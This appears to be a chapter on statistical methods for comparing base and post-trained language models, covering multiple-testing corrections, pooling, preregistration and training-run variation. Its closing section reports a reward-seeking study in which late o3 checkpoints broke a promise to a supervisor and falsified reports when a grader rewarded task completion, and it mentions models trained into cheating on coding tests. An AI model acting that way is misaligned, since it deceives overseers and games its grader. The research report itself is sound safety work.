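A p-value below 0.05 is weak evidence when it is the smallest of several hundred. Suppose researchers compare the base and tuned versions of six models, using five manipulations, three outcomes and eight topics. If they test the interaction in every combination, they run 6 × 5 × 3 × 8 = 720 tests. Even if post-training had changed none of the responses, about 36 would be significant at the 5% level. A paper that described only the ten most striking results would give the false impression that post-training had changed many responses.

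The real number of possible tests is larger, because researchers also choose the scale, the judge, the prompt wording and the boundaries between subgroups. Two scales, two judges and three wordings give twelve versions of each test, or 8,640 tests in total. Versions of the same test tend to give similar results, so there won't be twelve times as many false positives. But researchers can still settle on the version that looks best, often without realizing that they have searched for it.

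Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, in 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question, anchor and rule for outliers. Depending on these choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

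The choice of judge can matter as much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge the accuracy of 600 question–answer pairs. Switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 points, although the judges' own accuracy rarely changed much.

The rule for removing duplicates can determine whether a result is significant. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation changes a model's next verdict. A software bug had run some prompts twice for one of the twelve models, Qwen3 30B. When Temkit kept the first copy of each, the model showed no significant effect (corrected p = 0.17). Keeping the last copy or a random one gave a significant effect (p < 0.00001) in the opposite direction to the effect in most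 other models. Temkit reported all three results.

Defining subgroups from the results can also bias the estimates. If researchers select the items on which the base model rarely agreed without a user's opinion, some of those rates will be low by chance, so the estimate of the base model's response effect will be too large and that of the interaction too small. As with matched items, researchers can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the items and another to measure the effects.

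### A subgroup claim compares two interactions

"Post-training made the model defer more on medical questions" suggests that the change was larger there than elsewhere. If D is the interaction between training and manipulation within a topic, the claim is about D(medical) − D(other topics), which is a three-way interaction with topic. A significant D for medicine and a non-significant D for law do not establish this difference, just as separate tests of a base and a tuned model do not establish an interaction. Even a real difference in percentage points may come only from the topics' different starting rates.

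Differences between subgroups are hard to estimate. Suppose each of eight topics has 100 items and the interaction varies between items with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error is then 1.2 points for the overall interaction, 3.5 for one topic and 4.9 for the difference between two topics. The true difference between two topics must be about 14 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

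Chance alone also makes topics look different. If the true interaction were the same in all eight topics, the highest and lowest estimates would still differ by about 10 points on average. A chart of the topics sorted by estimate would show a smooth gradient, and it's easy to invent an explanation for whichever topic comes first.

### One unlucky baseline

The 720 tests are not independent, because many of them reuse the same measurements. If a study compares five manipulations with the same plain prompt, all five interactions contain the same B0 and T0. Suppose the base model happens to agree 4 points less often than usual on the plain prompt. All five of the base model's response effects are then 4 points too large, and all five interactions are 4 points too small. Five results in the same direction could therefore all come from one unlucky measurement, so their agreement is weaker confirmation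 than it looks.

When the errors in the cells are independent and equally large, any two of these interactions have a correlation of 0.5. Comparisons of several tuned models with the same base model also share that model's measurements. The expected number of false positives is still 36, but they tend to occur together, so one study may have very few and another far more than 36.

A systematic error in a shared baseline also affects every comparison that uses it. Temkit's first program for reading answers missed some "yes" answers in the conversations without earlier verdicts. This error, which more data would not have revealed, made the baseline look too negative and shrank the estimated overall effect from −0.17 to −0.14 standard deviations.

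Researchers can reduce chance error in the shared baseline by collecting more answers to the plain prompt. When k manipulations are compared with the same plain prompt, sampling error is smallest for a given total number of answers if the plain prompt gets √k times as many answers as each manipulation. With five manipulations, it should get about 2.2 times as many.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg by hand

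Corrections for multiple testing control one of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, the set of tests that the researchers correct together. Without correction, it is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, for eight independent tests at the 5% significance level with no true effects. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Controlling it allows some false findings as long as they are a small share of the findings on average.

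The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with eight tests, compares the first with 0.05/8, the second with 0.05/7 and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and counts the results at ranks 1 through k as findings.

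| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Passes Holm? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | yes | 0.0063 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0071 | yes | 0.0125 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | no | 0.0188 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0100 | no | 0.0250 | yes |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.0125 | no | 0.0313 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0167 | no | 0.0375 | no |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0250 | no | 0.0438 | no |
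| 8 | 0.60 | 0.0500 | no | 0.0500 | no |

Six of the eight results are significant without correction, two under Holm and five under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the estimated share of false positives among the significant results, here to 5%. If none of the eight effects were real, an average of 8 × 0.026 = 0.21 results would meet a cutoff of 0.026. Five results meet it, so the estimated share of false ones is 0.21/5, or 4%. At a cutoff of 0.041, the estimated share is 0.33/6, or 5.5%, which is over the limit.

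The procedure counts every result up to the last p-value that passes, so a result can miss its own threshold and still count. If the fourth p-value were 0.0255 instead of 0.019, it would be above its threshold of 0.025, but it would still count because the fifth passes.

Holm's guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg covers every kind of dependence by dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, about 2.7. Under those thresholds, only the first two results would be significant.

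Both methods also assume that each p-value is correct on its own. Arawjo found that tests on uncorrected scores from judge models produce too many false positives, and that for many numeric measures of agreement, the risk is highest when the judge and human raters agree almost perfectly. In one demonstration, scores from a real judge with "substantial agreement" showed a highly significant difference where none existed. Arawjo proposes having people label a small sample, using it to estimate the judge's error, and adjusting the tests to account for that error. Corrections for multiple testing cannot replace this step, because they make the significance threshold stricter without removing the bias from the p-values.

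### What counts as one family

Researchers have to decide which tests to correct together, and the decision can change the result. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues report Holm's correction for three different families of tests. They tested whether moving a format instruction affects two models differently and found a p-value of 0.0059.

| Family | Rank | Holm threshold | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 primary hypotheses | 4 | 0.0167 | yes |
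| 13 tests from the same experiment | 2 | 0.0042 | no |
| All 41 contrasts | 18 | 0.0021 | no |

They adopt the family of six because it matches the claims they make, and argue that using the largest family would penalize them for including replications and control checks. That is reasonable, but readers can be sure the result did not influence the choice only if the researchers fixed the family beforehand. The families lead to different conclusions here because the aim is to avoid even one false positive. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the thresholds would be 0.033, 0.0077 and 0.022, and the result would pass in all three families.

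Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, fine-tuned five small chat models with several rewards and ran 166 tests of whether sycophancy or accuracy improved. They made the broadest choice, treating all 166 tests as one Benjamini–Hochberg family, because they considered the false discovery rate a property of everything a paper reports. The procedure accepted 77 results, all with p-values of 0.0228 or less. On average, up to about four of 77 such results would be false, but the procedure cannot identify which ones.

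Including many obvious effects in a Benjamini–Hochberg family makes it easier for a doubtful subgroup result to pass, even though the family is larger. A result with a p-value of 0.0228 passed because 76 others were at least as strong, which raised the threshold at its rank to 0.0232. If it had been the smallest of the 166 p-values, the threshold would have been 0.0003. Under Holm, the threshold at its actual rank would have been 0.0006. The limit on the average error rate still holds for the whole list, but the rate may be much higher among the doubtful results.

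Mytsyk and colleagues argue that their tests are positively dependent because tests within a run share items and a starting model. This is plausible, and all their tests are one-sided tests for improvement. Positive dependence is harder to assume for two-sided tests of interactions, where a shared error can push some estimates up and others down.

Statistical significance after correction also doesn't explain why an effect appeared. Mytsyk and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of answers that change when the prompt includes a user's view. In one of their runs, this share fell by 24 points and the drop remained significant after correction, but the model had collapsed into giving one answer to every question, with accuracy close to 50%. A model that always answers "true" scores as not sycophantic because its answer is the same whether or not the prompt includes a user's view.

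A sensible rule is to correct for every test that the researchers would have reported as a finding if it had come out significant. *Before the Word* (2026), a study of how small models represent names, similarly groups its tests into families by hypothesis, corrects within each family, and leaves exploratory analyses without a confirmatory correction. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of image editing, reports results for 19 subtypes of task, several of them with 21 or fewer items. It treats the order of the subtypes as exploratory and bases its claims on five broader categories with at least 56 items each. Using fewer, larger subgroups reduces both the number of tests and the error of each estimate.

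### Testing for any difference between subgroups

Before naming a special topic, researchers can test whether the topics differ at all. Let D_j be the estimated interaction in topic j, SE_j its standard error and D̄ the average of the estimates, weighted by their precision. The statistic

Q = Σ (D_j − D̄)² / SE_j²

measures how far the topics lie from their average compared with what noise would produce. If all J topics have the same true interaction and their errors are independent, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom and averages J − 1.

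Suppose eight topics give interactions of 20, 17, 14, 7, 1, −4, −5 and −10 points, each with a standard error of 10. Their average is 5. Only the first topic is significant on its own (p = 0.046), but Q is 8.8, not far above the expected 7 (p = 0.27). A researcher therefore has no good reason to single out the first topic and report that post-training changed the response only there.

This one test replaces 28 comparisons between pairs of topics. In a regression, the equivalent test compares the fit with all seven three-way terms to the fit with none of them. Temkit's study includes such a test of whether the effect of earlier verdicts differed between clearly good, ambiguous and clearly bad items (p < 0.001). That p-value is probably too small, because the regression had random intercepts for models but no random slopes for items.

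Topics may still differ when Q is non-significant. If the true interactions varied between topics with a standard deviation of 5 points, the test in this example would detect that variation only 13% of the time. After a non-significant result with so little power, researchers can report the overall interaction and say that the data are too imprecise to compare topics. If they predicted a difference for one topic before seeing the data, they should test that contrast directly, because a general test for any pattern of differences has less power to detect a specific one.

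### Partial pooling

Partial pooling offers estimates for the individual topics without taking each at face value. It assumes that the true interactions come from a common distribution and pulls each estimate toward the common mean:

pooled estimate = mean + w · (estimate − mean)

w = s² / (s² + SE²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true interactions across topics. In the example, the eight estimates have a variance of about 125. Noise accounts for 100 of that, leaving 25 for s². The weight w is therefore 25/125, or 0.2, so the first topic's estimate of 20 points becomes 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8. The last topic's estimate of −10 becomes 2, and the gap between the two topics shrinks from 30 points to 6.

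The weight w depends on how precise the data are. If more items lowered the standard error to 2.5 points while s stayed at 5, w would rise to 0.8 and an estimate of 20 would become 17. Pooling also narrows the intervals. The first topic's 95% interval runs from 0 to 40 points before pooling and from about −3 to 19 afterward. The pooled interval allows for uncertainty in the mean but not in s.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a multilevel model can make corrections unnecessary. A classical correction widens an estimate's interval but leaves the estimate unchanged, while a multilevel model moves the estimates toward each other. It moves them most when the groups differ little, which is also when searching through the groups is most likely to mislead. Gelman and colleagues reject the framework of counting false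 positives and treat the problem as estimating many effects well.

Pooling alone doesn't guarantee any false-positive or false-discovery rate, and it works badly if the assumed distribution is wrong. If seven topics have an interaction near 3 and one truly has 20, pooling may pull that topic's estimate down to 8 and hide the most important finding. With only eight topics, s is also uncertain, and if it is estimated as zero, pooling gives every topic the same estimate.

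Pooling reduces false findings only among the effects that the model pools. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, makes no further correction for multiple comparisons because its model includes random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. Those random effects pull together the estimates for individual participants and conclusions. If the differences between the three kinds of reader were ordinary regression coefficients, the random effects would not pull them together, and the argument would not cover those comparisons. Pooling topics also does not correct for a researcher trying four judges and reporting only one.

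Developers who want the best estimate for each topic should use partial pooling, but if they want a list of topics to investigate, with a known limit on false alarms, they need a correction for multiple testing or a second round of data.

### Confirmation on fresh prompts

Researchers can easily run a second round of tests on a language model. They can search one set of prompts in any way they like, write down what they found, and test it on prompts they didn't use in the search. If all 720 interactions were zero and 36 passed by chance, about 1.8 of those would pass again at the 5% level, half of them in the opposite direction from the first result. Applying Holm's correction to the 36 would keep the chance of even one false confirmation below 5%. Researchers don't need to correct for the original 720 in the second round, because the new data didn't influence which results they selected.

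The second round needs new items, not just more answers to the old ones. It should also be larger than the first, because the strongest effect found in a search is usually an overestimate. If the true interaction in the first topic is 8 points, a test with 100 new items and one answer per cell would confirm it only about 13% of the time. The chance rises to 99% with 100 answers per cell, if the true interaction varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points. That takes 40,000 answers, which is feasible when each is a single letter.

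*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure for comparing a model before and after a change. The researchers grouped prompts by topic and gave the same prompts to both versions of the model. For each group, one language model read about 20 pairs of responses and proposed a description of how they differed. Another then read responses to held-out prompts, without knowing which version wrote them, and scored how well each fitted the description. The researchers applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the results.

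They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On prompts about personal traits and views, an average of 108 of the 135 proposed differences passed when tested on new responses from the same models. On prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, only about 25 of 50 plausible differences did.

A difference found in one topic usually appeared in the others as well. For the 108 differences that passed, the average AUC was 0.74 on held-out prompts from the same group and 0.69 on prompts from other groups, where 0.5 is chance. A researcher who checked only the original topic would have correctly confirmed the difference but been wrong to call it a topic effect.

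Fresh prompts from one source support claims about that source only. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which also tests proposed differences on held-out data, notes that its general user conversations may miss differences in specialized domains. Fresh prompts also leave the rest of the procedure unchanged, so errors there can persist. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe an automated search for better prompts and settings around a small model. The gain held up on new data, but an audit later found that the program had been sending the model the correct answers in the conversation, in both the first round and the replication. When Xu and Chen deliberately inserted faults into such a pipeline, replication reproduced the distortion in 9 of 20 cases.

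### Preregistration

A separate confirmation stage works only if the researchers cannot change the hypothesis after seeing the new data. *Preregistration* means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents requires the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the judge and its instructions, and the rule for handling refused or unreadable responses. For an interaction, the record should also state the scale, the neutral condition, the subgroups and the family of tests.

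In studies with human participants, a dated plan is fairly good evidence that the data came later, since recruiting people takes time and money. With language models, researchers can run an experiment in an afternoon and then register the plan. Vaccaro therefore asks them to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. Someone who tried fifteen wordings has done nothing wrong, but may have registered the one that happened to give the expected result. Xu and Chen point to a stricter standard, which is to confirm the finding on the first suitable model released after the plan.

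A registered plan is useful even when researchers depart from it, because readers can check whether the departure changed the results. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical information, registered a Holm correction across six models and a rule that excluded empty responses. The published analysis instead counted GPT-5.2's empty responses as harmful omissions. A table of deviations shows that under the registered rule, the result is significant for the other five models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08).

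Preregistration also shows how often informed predictions fail. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studies prompts optimized to help the subgroup on which a model performs worst. It registered 18 predictions for follow-up studies after extensive work with these measurements. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. On one benchmark, two gains were statistically significant, but neither carried over to a second model.

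### When a language model does the searching

Developers increasingly use language models to look for patterns in another model's behavior, because they can generate hypotheses faster than any research team. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how many of the reported patterns are real. In one task, the searching model had to find dishes for which the target model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it had to find situations where an image generator draws too many right-handed people.

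Madras and colleagues tested five common search methods, from asking the target model about itself to letting an agent run its own queries and keep a research log. None used statistical tests, so a pattern counted as a discovery when the searching model judged it to be one. They then checked every discovery with 100 new queries. If a pattern is not real, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the number of large p-values can be used to estimate how many discoveries are false.

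False discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95 across methods. On the text tasks, the average was 0.93 for asking the target and 0.27 for the agent with a research log. On the image tasks, about half of that agent's discoveries were false.

To control the rate, Madras and colleagues used *e-values*. An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It resembles the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the hypothesis of no effect at fair odds. One formula turns a p-value into an e-value:

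E = κ · p^(κ − 1)

The researcher must choose the constant κ, which lies between 0 and 1, in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. If a second batch of queries also gives a p-value of 0.01, the two e-values multiply to 25. Researchers can therefore keep collecting data on a promising hypothesis, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

The *eBH procedure* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg idea to e-values. For K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate α, it counts the k largest e-values as discoveries, where k is the highest number for which all of them are at least K/(α · k). With 20 hypotheses and a target of 0.1, a single discovery requires an e-value of at least 200, while five discoveries require e-values of at least 40 each. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α under any dependence between the hypotheses, so it also covers interactions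 that share a baseline.

Adding eBH to the five search methods cut the average false discovery rate on the text tasks to 0.02 or less. On the image tasks, the averages were between 0.07 and 0.19, so some exceeded the target of 0.1. Madras and colleagues suspect this happened because some of the hypotheses were not valid, testable claims. With eBH, the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average from the same number of queries, half of which now went to testing.

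The paper's method, DISCO, recovers much of this loss. Standard eBH needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high makes the thresholds needlessly strict. DISCO uses the number it actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, it limits the information about earlier results that the searching model receives when choosing the next hypothesis. On the text tasks, DISCO averaged 7.1 verified discoveries per run, compared with 4.0 for the best search without false discovery control and 3.0 for that search with eBH. Its estimated false discovery rate was below 0.01.

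A simpler rule, which accepts any hypothesis whose e-value exceeds 1/α, made slightly more discoveries on the text tasks (7.9), with an estimated false discovery rate of 0.01. However, the rule doesn't guarantee control of that rate, which exceeded the target in simulations where real patterns were rare. Subgroup searches across base and tuned models could easily resemble those simulations, because most combinations of topic, manipulation and outcome may have no special interaction.

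## From a difference between two checkpoints to an effect of post-training

Comparing one base model with one tuned model supports a claim only about those two sets of weights, however many prompts the researchers use. More prompts can show that the tuned model responds more strongly to a user's opinion, but not whether the training would have the same effect if the developer ran it again, used other data or started from another base model. The claim that "post-training makes models defer more" covers all of these cases, so it needs evidence from several training runs, datasets and model families.

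*The MultiBERTs* (2021) raised the same issue for pretraining, using repeated runs of BERT, an early language model. A difference between two trained models may be a reliable effect of the training procedure or a quirk of one model. To account for this, the paper resamples the training runs as well as the test examples when computing error bars.

Let φ be the standard deviation of the true interaction between families, σ its standard deviation between repeated runs in one family, and ε the standard error of measuring a single run with a limited number of prompts. If a study has F families with S runs each, and the measurement errors are independent, the variance of its average interaction is

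φ²/F + (σ² + ε²)/(F·S)

The table uses made-up values of 8 points for φ, 4 for σ and 2 for ε.

| Study | Standard error for a claim about families in general |
|---|---|
| One family, one run | 9.2 points |
| One family, one run, unlimited prompts | 8.9 points |
| One family, five runs | 8.2 points |
| Six families, one run each | 3.7 points |

A study of one pair would normally base its error bar on the 2 points alone. For a claim about one training recipe applied to one base model, the standard error excludes φ and is 4.5 points with one run and 2.0 points with five.

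### How much training runs differ

A *random seed* is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in the seed show how much results vary when nothing of interest has changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error bar papers usually quote. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five similar runs were enough to show that fine-tuning raised harmfulness scores in every setting. But the size of the increase varied, and in the most extreme case a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Random sampling of the answers may account for part of that gap.

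A single seed can also produce a convincing trend that disappears with more seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a model whose errors fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as its training set grew to 2,600 items. When the researchers retrained it at all four training-set sizes with three new seeds, the average error was between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size, a difference of one test item.

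Even within a run, the result depends on when training stops. Across 75 fine-tuning runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 points of accuracy, though some of that gap is noise in the test. Choosing the best-looking checkpoint for release therefore adds another source of variation.

Repeating only the fine-tuning misses the variation from pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 pretraining runs with different seeds. Scores on held-out tasks did not predict, at any of 42 checkpoints, which runs would later do well. Once fine-tuned, the runs quickly separated into distinct tiers and stayed in them. Base models that look equally good can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

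### Six families that agree

If post-training had no consistent effect, each family's interaction would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that all n interactions have the same sign would then be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is the p-value of a two-sided *sign test*. It is 0.031 for six families and 0.0625 for five, so a study with five families cannot reach the 0.05 threshold with this test even if all five interactions have the same sign. In Laubrock's comparison of released models, d' fell on average in all six families, which is just enough to reach the threshold.

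Counting pairs instead of families exaggerates the evidence. All seven of Ren and Wang's pairs showed less priming after tuning, which gives p = 0.016 if the pairs are independent. But four of the pairs were Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Counting those as one family leaves four families in total and gives p = 0.125.

A t-test over the family averages also uses the size of each effect, so it can detect a consistent effect with fewer families, but it assumes that the effects are roughly normally distributed. Its 95% confidence interval extends about 1.05 standard deviations on each side of the mean with six families, 2.5 with three and 9 with two. Clustering a regression's standard errors by model doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. *GYROval* (2026) warns that with 11 to 20 models, such tests give false positives 8 to 12% of the time instead of 5%.

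An average over families can also hide real differences between them. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that pooling families makes an estimate more precise but can make it less informative about any particular recipe. For example, Burnat and Davidson's tuned models seemed to react to an evaluation framing in opposite directions depending on the family. Researchers should show each family's estimate next to the average.

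It is also unclear what the families are a sample of. They are not a random sample of possible language models, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out how hard it is to define the population that a few studied models represent. The families may not be independent either, since developers can train on overlapping web text or on each other's model outputs.

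### Base models that have already seen instructions

The "before" model in a before-and-after comparison has often been trained on more than ordinary text, because many developers add *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialized data. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), these data often include material in an instruction format. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that OLMo 2 was trained first on about 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text and then on a smaller mix that included synthetic data meant to strengthen weak skills. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that recent coding models such as GLM-5 are trained at this stage on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agent-style data.

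Web text may contain answers written by chat assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out such answers in the training data of base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean alternative.

Suppose a user's opinion raises agreement by 5 points after pretraining, 15 after midtraining and 25 after post-training. If the developer releases the midtrained model as the base, the measured interaction is 10 points, although instruction data added up to 20 points across the two later stages. An interaction of zero could mean that midtraining had already produced the whole effect. Two model families can also differ only because their developers put the same kind of data in different stages. Laubrock suspects that the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models had seen such data before post-training. These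 models already judged negated statements perfectly, so post-training could not improve their performance.

### Designs from weak to strong

Each design in this table rules out more alternative explanations than the one above it.

| Design | What it rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched base and tuned models | Very little | Pretraining data, architecture, size or post-training |
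| A base model and its own tuned version | Differences in pretraining and architecture | Any part of post-training, or chance in one run |
| Checkpoints after each stage | Stages at which the response did not change | Any part of the stage where it changed, or chance in one run |
| Repeated runs with different seeds | Chance in one run | Anything the runs have in common |
| The same base model fine-tuned under assigned conditions, with several seeds | Everything the conditions have in common | The assigned difference, whose effect may not carry over to other base models or larger training runs |

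The developers of OLMo 3 published checkpoints for several lines of post-training that start from one base model, so we can compare both stages and lines. On newspaper texts, Laubrock measured a d' of +0.60 in the base model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to +0.08 in the line for the reasoning model and to −0.28 in the line for the conversational model. On chat messages, d' in the conversational line changed little with supervised fine-tuning (from −0.05 to −0.09) and fell to −0.30 only with preference training. So the change can come at different stages for different inputs. A checkpoint after preference training also shows only how that stage affects a model that has already had this particular supervised fine-tuning.

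When researchers assign the data for each run, they can vary one ingredient and hold the rest constant, but they still need enough runs. If all three runs under one condition score higher than all three under another, a test that shuffles the runs between conditions gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs each, the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one. This applies to Choi's three seeds and to two of the studies below.

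### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* whether a model's cognitive biases come from pretraining, instruction data or chance. They measured 32 biases, each as the difference between a model's answers to a neutral prompt and its answers to one with a misleading element. To test anchoring, for example, they asked whether the model would allocate more than 74% of a budget before asking how much it would allocate. A bias score is therefore a response effect, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

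The study used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The original instruction tuning had changed some of their biases in opposite directions.

| | OLMo, base → tuned | T5, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect (overvaluing sure outcomes) | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

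For valid arguments, the interaction between tuning and the misleading element is −0.36 in OLMo and +0.53 in T5. The two models had different instruction data, so either the data or the base model could explain the difference. Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately: Tulu-2, which consists of dialogues, and a sample of Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They used three seeds for each combination, for a total of twelve runs. To save computation, they used *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

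Most OLMo-based models still scored below zero on the certainty effect and the belief bias for valid arguments, and most T5-based models scored above zero, whichever instruction dataset they were trained on. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base also resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The *silhouette score*, which measures how well items fit their assigned groups, was 0.104 for models grouped by base, 0.028 for models grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups.

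Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Instruction tuning still changed the scores substantially, with four of the six base scores in the table moving from almost zero to an absolute value of at least 0.3. The swap suggests that the direction of some of these changes depends on the base model, so instruction tuning may increase belief bias in one model family but not in another.

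The evidence that the base model matters more than the fine-tuning data is suggestive but limited. The silhouette score of 0.104, out of a maximum of 1, indicates heavily overlapping groups, and models with different bases were only 12% further apart on average than models with the same base. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining data. LoRA may have exaggerated the base model's influence by restricting how far fine-tuning could change it. Fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models trained by other people showed the same grouping, which makes that explanation less likely, but they add only two more base models.

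Repeating the runs showed that a single run can be unreliable. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the originally released models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5), even though the runs were meant to reproduce those models.

### What the grader wants

Reinforcement learning rewards a model based on scores from a *grader*, an automated process that evaluates its outputs. The model might learn to do what users and developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by giving models beliefs under which the grader rewards the opposite of what users or developers want.

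They did this by fine-tuning, since a model might disbelieve a strange preference stated in the prompt or recognize it as a test. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The *gap* is the first copy's log-odds of writing double quotes minus the second's, so it is positive if the model favors the grader's preference. The documents give users the opposite preference because a model trained only on the grader's might infer that users share it. The gap is a response effect in which an implanted belief replaces the change to the prompt, and its growth during training is an interaction.

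The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, without safety training. They used three features of coding style and all six pairs of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Each belief had two opposite versions, so they fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader grew between the early and the late checkpoint against all three other authorities, with posterior probabilities that each round to 1.000. For the three pairs without the grader, the probabilities were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98, and the changes were much smaller. These control pairs make a general increase in responsiveness to implanted beliefs an unlikely explanation, since it would have enlarged all six gaps.

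The largest effect appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although using it would complete the task.

| Promise broken | Grader rewards honesty | Grader rewards finishing the task | Response effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

The interaction is 62 percentage points, or about 3.5 in log-odds. No change of scale can remove it, because the early checkpoint's range lies entirely inside the late checkpoint's.

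Later checkpoints also mentioned the implanted facts more often in their reasoning, which could enlarge the gap without any change in whom the model tries to please. When Højmark and colleagues kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew on average, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each of the three pairs with the grader. But this check discards nearly all of the early checkpoint's responses on ten of the tests and leaves no usable data on several.

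Even a posterior probability of 1.000 accounts only for the randomness of the sampled responses. Each combination of feature, authorities and direction had one fine-tuned model per checkpoint, so the probabilities leave out variation between fine-tuning runs. The honesty result comes from four fine-tuned models. It also held in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports, but that test used the same four models, so it can't show whether newly fine-tuned models would behave the same way.

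The four checkpoints come from one run, so they are not four replications either. Højmark and colleagues list this as a limitation. But they also found that the gap grew in two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, after reinforcement learning that led the models to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap for one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The change is in the same direction in all three model families, which is encouraging, but a sign test over three families gives p = 0.25, and training that teaches a model to cheat differs from o3's training.

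### Two thousand added judgments

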